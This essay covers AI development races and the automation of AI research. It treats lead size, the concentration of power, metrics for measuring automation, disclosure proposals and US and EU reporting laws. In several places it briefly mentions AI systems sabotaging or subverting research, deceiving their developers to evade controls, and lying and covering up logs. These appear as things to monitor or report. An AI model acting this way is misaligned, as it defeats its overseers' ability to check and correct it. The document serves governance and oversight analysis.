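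Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the decision with Amodei at all, because Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei has asked for outside evaluators inside companies and for government limits on the pace of development, so he isn't asking the public simply to trust him. But a company's account of its past restraint is weak evidence of what it would do with far more money at stake.

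Finally, a lead that buys time for safety work reduces the risk only if the extra time helps. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying alignment on the available models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Amodei thinks today's models are informative enough that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo also says alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but he doesn't expect people to have that time on the current path.

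Racing shortens the time available for safety work. It also draws people and AI labour away from safety research and into capabilities work, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

Safety work takes willingness as well as time. *The current bottleneck is political will* cites ratings by the organisation SaferAI in which the highest-rated developer, Anthropic, scores 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%. Much of that difference comes from work that developers know how to do but haven't done, and a longer lead won't help unless they decide to do it.

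### Concentrated power

A lead gives a developer time for safety work, but it also gives the developer power over everyone else. The 2013 race model represents that power only through the enmity between competitors. It leaves out the billions of people who aren't on any team. In the model, a working AI is a success whatever the winner does with it.

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recalls its earlier prediction that the race would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The roadmap shows how a well-meaning leader might contribute to the second outcome. After the handover, the company still has to deal with less careful competitors. It could share its alignment methods, if they are cheap enough for others to adopt, or support regulation that binds everyone. It could also outpace or sabotage its rivals, but a company able to do that could probably dominate governments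 too.

According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, publishing how developers train their models would make it much harder to build in secret loyalties (hidden instructions to serve a particular person or company). The United States would also lose much of its lead over China.

### Updating on three months or two years

A forecaster who learns the size of the lead has to combine these considerations. In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe from loss of control is 20% if the leader does no extra safety work. If the leader knows about its lead, uses it, and has safety work that more time would advance, a three-month lead would cut this risk by 5 percentage points and a two-year lead by 15. The leader has a 50% chance of recognising a three-month lead and a 90% chance of recognising a two-year one. The chance that more time helps is 70% in both cases. The short lead also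 adds 1 point of risk of catastrophe from concentrated power, and the long one adds 4.

If the chance that the leader is willing to slow down is w, the total risks in percentage points are

three months: 20 − 0.5 × w × 0.7 × 5 + 1

two years: 20 − 0.9 × w × 0.7 × 15 + 4.

| Chance that the leader is willing to slow down | Risk with a three-month lead | Risk with a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.8% | 23.1% |
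| 50% | 20.1% | 19.3% |
| 90% | 19.4% | 15.5% |

A two-year lead is safer than a three-month lead only if the chance that the leader is willing to pause is above about 39%. Someone who puts that chance at 50% should barely change their forecast on learning which lead is real. Learning that the lead is three months should change a forecast little whatever the leader's intentions, because such a lead is hard to recognise and allows only a short pause. Learning that it is two years should move the forecast a lot, up or down, but only for someone who already has a firm view of the leader's intentions.

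The break-even point depends on the assumptions. It would fall to 13% if concentrated power added only 2 points to the risk of a two-year lead. If two years of safety work cut the risk by only 8 points, the break-even point would rise to 91%, and a wide lead would almost always mean higher risk. Evidence that safety research is making progress therefore affects how to interpret a lead, as well as the estimate of the risk itself.

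In this example, learning how the leader would behave is much more useful than learning how far ahead it is. With a two-year lead, raising the chance that the leader is willing to use it for safety work from 10% to 90% lowers the risk by 7.6 points. If that chance is 50%, lengthening the lead from three months to two years lowers the risk by only 0.8 points. The most informative observation would be a leader holding back a finished model for safety work while a competitor was gaining on it, since a company that only wanted to look careful would be unlikely to do that.

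## Making the indicators visible: reporting proposals and laws

When a company holds back a finished model, outsiders can't tell whether it is doing so for safety work or to speed up its own research. Internal records could show which, but companies decide for themselves whether to publish most of them. Even when it invited METR in, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

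*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that in an extreme case, AI research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company that built them.

### Could a company hide an intelligence explosion?

A company whose AI had taken over most of its research would have reasons to keep that secret. Rivals might race harder if they knew, foreign spies would try harder to steal the model, and the government might stop the work or take control of it. The company would also have less reason to sell its best model, which might be worth more for research than as a product.

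Large projects are hard to keep secret because they usually need many people, any of whom could leak information. AI workers make secrecy easier, because a company can record everything an AI agent writes and erase its memory afterwards. A few senior researchers could direct thousands of agents while other employees worked on projects that revealed little about the overall pace of progress. But the company would have to trust its agents to keep its secrets, and a model that deceives its developer may also leak them.

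Raising money is a bigger obstacle to secrecy, since AI companies attract investors by showing their products and growth. A secretive company could keep selling older models, or give a few rich customers, such as trading firms, limited access to better ones. It could also seek government funding, although some officials would then know about the project. Selling shares to the public makes secrecy harder, as Anthropic's disclosures to prospective investors showed.

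Satellite images can't show how a company uses its chips, and the company would build most of its capacity before an intelligence explosion that lasted only months. To notice a surplus of chips, outsiders would have to know how much computing power the company's customers were using.

Employees might still reveal what was happening. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra calls this very plausible but doubts that rumours at San Francisco parties could justify costly decisions in Washington or Brussels. Years of exaggerated claims about AI have also made the public sceptical, so an employee who announced that AI was massively speeding up research might seem to be advertising. Logs or internal papers would be more convincing, but taking them is riskier for the employee.

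Competition limits secrecy too. A company can keep its best models private and sell weaker ones only if no competitor offers something better, which is why OpenBrain's large lead matters in *AI 2027*. The leading companies' public models are now so close in capability that a developer would soon lose customers if it held back its best models. Secrecy therefore becomes easier as the lead widens, which is also when outsiders most need to know what the leader is doing. For now, partial secrecy is more likely than a completely hidden intelligence explosion. The public knows that AI research is accelerating but has little evidence about how much or why.

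### Fourteen things a company could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics to fill this gap. Chan works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The metrics track how far companies have automated AI research, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still check the work. They fall into four groups by how a company would collect them.

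| Group | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks | High | Low |
| Experiments | Scores of AI, people and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that monitoring catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
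| Experiments | Compute efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Surveys | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Operations | Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Operations | Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
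| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Distribution of computing power | Moderate to high | High |
| Organisation | Capital share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Organisation | List of actions AI may take without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Compute efficiency bears most directly on takeoff speed. It is the yearly percentage fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. At the pace Epoch AI found for training algorithms, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, that fall is 60%. At double the pace it is 84%, and at four times the pace it is 97.5%. Because the percentages get closer together as they approach 100, acceleration is clearer when the same reductions are given as yearly factors of 2.5, 6.3 and 40.

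The metric has two main weaknesses. First, it doesn't measure the best score anyone can reach. A company might keep cutting the compute it needs to score 50% on a benchmark while its best model stayed at 75%. Second, some algorithms help more in larger training runs, so a company that only bought more chips could record an efficiency gain without discovering anything. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers, the design behind today's language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger.

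Software could measure how researchers spend their time by using AI to classify the activity on their screens. A shift from writing code to instructing AI or checking its work would be strong evidence of automation. But the software would miss thinking done away from a screen, and a change in company priorities could shift how people spend their time without any automation. Employees may also object to the surveillance.

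Time records would be especially useful alongside output figures. If Anthropic's contributors spent the same amount of time on review while merging eight times as much code, each line would get an eighth as much human review time.

The distribution of computing power shows how much goes to training, experiments, customers and the company's own AI agents. If the agents' share rises from 5% to 20% while the customers' share falls from 50% to 40%, the ratio of agent use to customer use grows fivefold, which company growth alone wouldn't explain. However, a change in customer demand would also move the ratio, and a more efficient model could do the same research on fewer chips, so the agents' share might fall even as automation increased. For Anthropic, these records would show whether it gave its researchers many more chips for experiments, as Tadepalli suspects.

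Capital share is the simplest of these four metrics to calculate:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100.

Suppose a company spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 75%. It then replaces $500 million of staff costs with $500 million of computing for AI agents, and the share rises to 87.5%. The share would also have risen to 87.5% if the company had kept all its staff and spent an extra $4 billion on a larger training run. More expensive chips could also raise the share.

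Because of this ambiguity, Chan and colleagues propose reading the metrics in combination. In the first case, the number of researchers falls and internal agents use more computing power. In the second, the number of researchers stays the same and the extra computing power goes to training. Similarly, more AI involvement in major decisions might be harmless if the AI's work were improving, but would be alarming if defects were also rising.

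Even a full set of metrics could miss the start of an explosion. Most of them record automation that has already happened, and one remaining human task can hold back everything else. If AI instantly does a share f of the work and people do the rest at their old speed, research can become at most

1 ÷ (1 − f)

times as fast. The limit is 10 times when f is 90% and 100 times when f is 99%. A rise of nine percentage points in the metric would therefore raise the limit tenfold, provided that chips didn't become the bottleneck first.

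Companies would collect most of the data themselves, and they might understate automation if they feared government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations check the results or run the surveys. They also encourage outsiders to estimate staff numbers and computing use from public sources, though such estimates can't show in detail how companies use their chips.

### Why better data might not settle the argument

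In July 2025, CSET brought together researchers from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss the automation of AI research. Toner and colleagues published the findings in January 2026. They concluded that extreme scenarios might be hard to detect or rule out in advance, even with new data. Participants had several different pictures of how automation might proceed:

- AI does more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next until progress explodes.
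- AI does more and more of the research, but improvements become so hard to find that progress levels off.
- AI automates some tasks, such as coding, while tasks it can't do hold back the rest.
- People keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so progress may be fast but still depends on them.

All four begin with AI doing a growing share of the existing work, so growth in that share is weak evidence for any one of them.

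People on both sides can also explain away awkward results. When AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic could blame limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a sudden improvement once developers fixed them. Rapid automation of coding might mean that other tasks will soon follow, or only that coding is unusually easy to specify and check. A bottleneck that nobody has hit yet may not exist, or may lie further ahead.

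Toner and colleagues still think better data would help. They arrange research tasks as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, proposing ideas, and setting the direction of research. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. How fast AI climbs the lower rungs is some evidence of when it will reach the top, but direct evidence may come only shortly before full automation. It would also help to know whether human researchers keep moving to new tasks, since only the fourth picture clearly predicts that they will.

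It is also uncertain how soon faster AI research would affect the world outside AI companies. An AI that can do all AI research might still need large amounts of real-world data, or slow trial and error, to become good at biology or manufacturing. That could give governments time to respond after research inside the companies had sped up. If the AI could learn new fields from very little data, there would be almost no delay.

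The CSET conclusion summarises a discussion among experts, and the evidence has improved since. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic led Davidson to reject the most severe versions of the compute bottleneck. Internal records can therefore narrow the disagreement, even if they can't show where progress will stop.

### Cotra's proposals and a task list for research

Companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model. Cotra wants them to publish their best internal scores every three months, whether or not they have released anything. Readers could then see if the gap between internal and public models was widening. But the scores would stop being useful once the best models reached the top of the scale, so she also wants evidence of what AI does inside companies.

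One measure she proposes is the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. Company leaders often boast about how much code AI writes, but human review can still limit the pace. A rising share would suggest that AI had become more capable, that the company trusted it more, or both. The measure could miss changes that a person approved without reading, because they would look human-reviewed. Chan and colleagues' metric on defects would help expose this.

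Cotra also wants companies to report how much new AI tools speed up the teams that get them before others, and to disclose their most worrying safety incidents, such as a model lying about something important and covering up the logs. She considers observed productivity the clearest signal of an explosion but also a very late one.

To keep their individual figures private, companies could send them to a third party that published only an industry aggregate. Cotra doubts this would hide much, because there are so few companies. Suppose AI writes and reviews an average of 40% of code changes across three equally weighted companies. A company whose own figure is 20% can calculate that the other two average 50%. If the aggregate covered only two companies, each could work out the other's figure exactly.

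Government agencies could collect the figures confidentially instead. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* compares this to a central bank requiring private information from financial companies to judge the risk to the whole system. Cotra thinks public disclosure would work better because an agency with 10 or even 50 people might struggle to interpret unfamiliar evidence quickly, and outside experts couldn't check its conclusions. She gives Arvind Narayanan as an example of a known sceptic whose change of mind would carry weight, but records he couldn't see would be unlikely to persuade him.

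Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) addresses the lack of an agreed list of what AI researchers do. The US government's O\*NET database describes the tasks in about 1,000 occupations, but in very general terms. The first task it lists for computer researchers is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI divides the work of a frontier developer into more than 60 tasks in six categories. One group of tasks covers watching training runs and fixing problems as they arise.

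Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and at 4, a person mainly supervises and approves the results. A task list like this could show which parts of the job a benchmark leaves out, and companies could use it to classify their records of AI use.

The first ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements. Averaging them would be misleading, because AI could score 5 on almost every task while people still chose all the experiments. Some human tasks might also disappear without anyone automating them, since AI agents may not need to write memos for one another. Epoch AI acknowledges that future AI might do research so differently that the list would miss what mattered.

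### What the laws require

Three US states have passed laws that cover the internal use of frontier models. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that use over 10²⁶ operations to train a model. These developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

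The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks by AI without human oversight, or AI escaping control. The definition does not include faster research, so a developer could apparently report that internal use posed little risk without mentioning that AI had doubled the pace of its research.

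Under California law, developers must also publish a safety report when they deploy a new model, but deployment means making the model available to others. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use, however capable the model is.

A developer's safety framework is an indirect way to learn about acceleration. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a framework includes a threshold for accelerated research, as Anthropic's does, the developer has a legal reason to take it seriously. But the developer writes the framework and can change the threshold, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

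SB 53's new whistleblower protections are narrow. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models and notices that progress has become five times as fast may not qualify. Other California labour laws still protect employees who report violations. SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. The employee must also reasonably believe that there is a specific and substantial danger or that the company has broken the law, and acceleration alone might not meet that test.

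New York's law closely resembles California's and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal summary. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers send their summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They need the office's agreement to report on any schedule other than every three months, whereas in California they only have to notify the state. From 2028, the office will also publish an annual report, which may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The report could include general findings about acceleration, as long as it left out trade secrets.

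Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), large developers must regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of their risk assessments for internal use. The law also protects employees who raise safety concerns (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its obligations, which is different from measuring the speed of its research. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the first disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin in January 2028.

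Under the EU AI Act, developers report directly to regulators, whereas California has them publish reports on released models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Act requires some disclosure of training compute, but Toner and colleagues found that neither the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor SB 53 did much to reveal how far companies had automated AI research. They add that the Act may not cover models that companies use internally outside the EU.

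| Law | Information about internal use or acceleration | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months or on the developer's schedule, since 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months or on an agreed schedule, from 2027 |
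| Illinois, SB 315 | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments; compliance audits | Emergency management agency receives the summaries | Regular summaries; yearly audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Some training compute; little about research automation | Regulators | Depends on whether the model is in scope |

None of the three state laws specifically requires a developer to report compute efficiency, researchers' time, the distribution of computing power or capital share. Their reporting rules come closest to covering Chan and colleagues' metric on attempts by AI to subvert research. In California and New York, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. Developers must report such an incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. They don't have to report lesser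 attempts, which might show a trend sooner.

Routine summaries could also be too infrequent. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's pace rises about sixfold between March and August, and a state agency would receive only one or two summaries in that time. A rule could require an extra report whenever a developer's pace doubled, but there would first have to be an agreed way to measure pace.

### Trade secrets and the danger of helping rivals

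Companies have legitimate reasons to resist disclosure. A developer may attract imitators if it reports unusually fast progress, or lose investors if it reports slow progress. A detailed breakdown of how it uses its computing power could reveal which research it considers most promising. California and New York allow developers to remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. Developers that do so must describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years.

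Strict reporting rules could reduce what governments learn. Some participants in the CSET workshop who had worked in government said companies were quite willing to share information informally. If the law required disclosure, company lawyers might restrict those conversations. A fixed list of indicators could also become outdated while companies were still spending time on it. Toner and colleagues therefore suggest that companies could give detailed information to the government and a more general account to the public.

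The line between public and secret information could depend on whether the information would help a rival do better research. A single figure for how much faster a company is improving its models reveals far less than the methods behind the speedup. Anthropic has announced that it met its acceleration threshold, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published their pretraining loss. These examples weaken the argument that all such figures must stay secret. But the companies chose what to publish and when, and they could stop if the next results were embarrassing.

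Publishing the pace would still carry a risk, because a rival that learned it was falling behind might cut safety work to catch up. Results from race models conflict on whether better information makes developers more careful or more reckless. If every frontier developer had to report on the same date, none would have to expose its position alone. Such a rule would be hard to apply to developers in China. For foreign companies beyond the reach of US and allied law, Toner and colleagues suggest that governments consider using their intelligence services.
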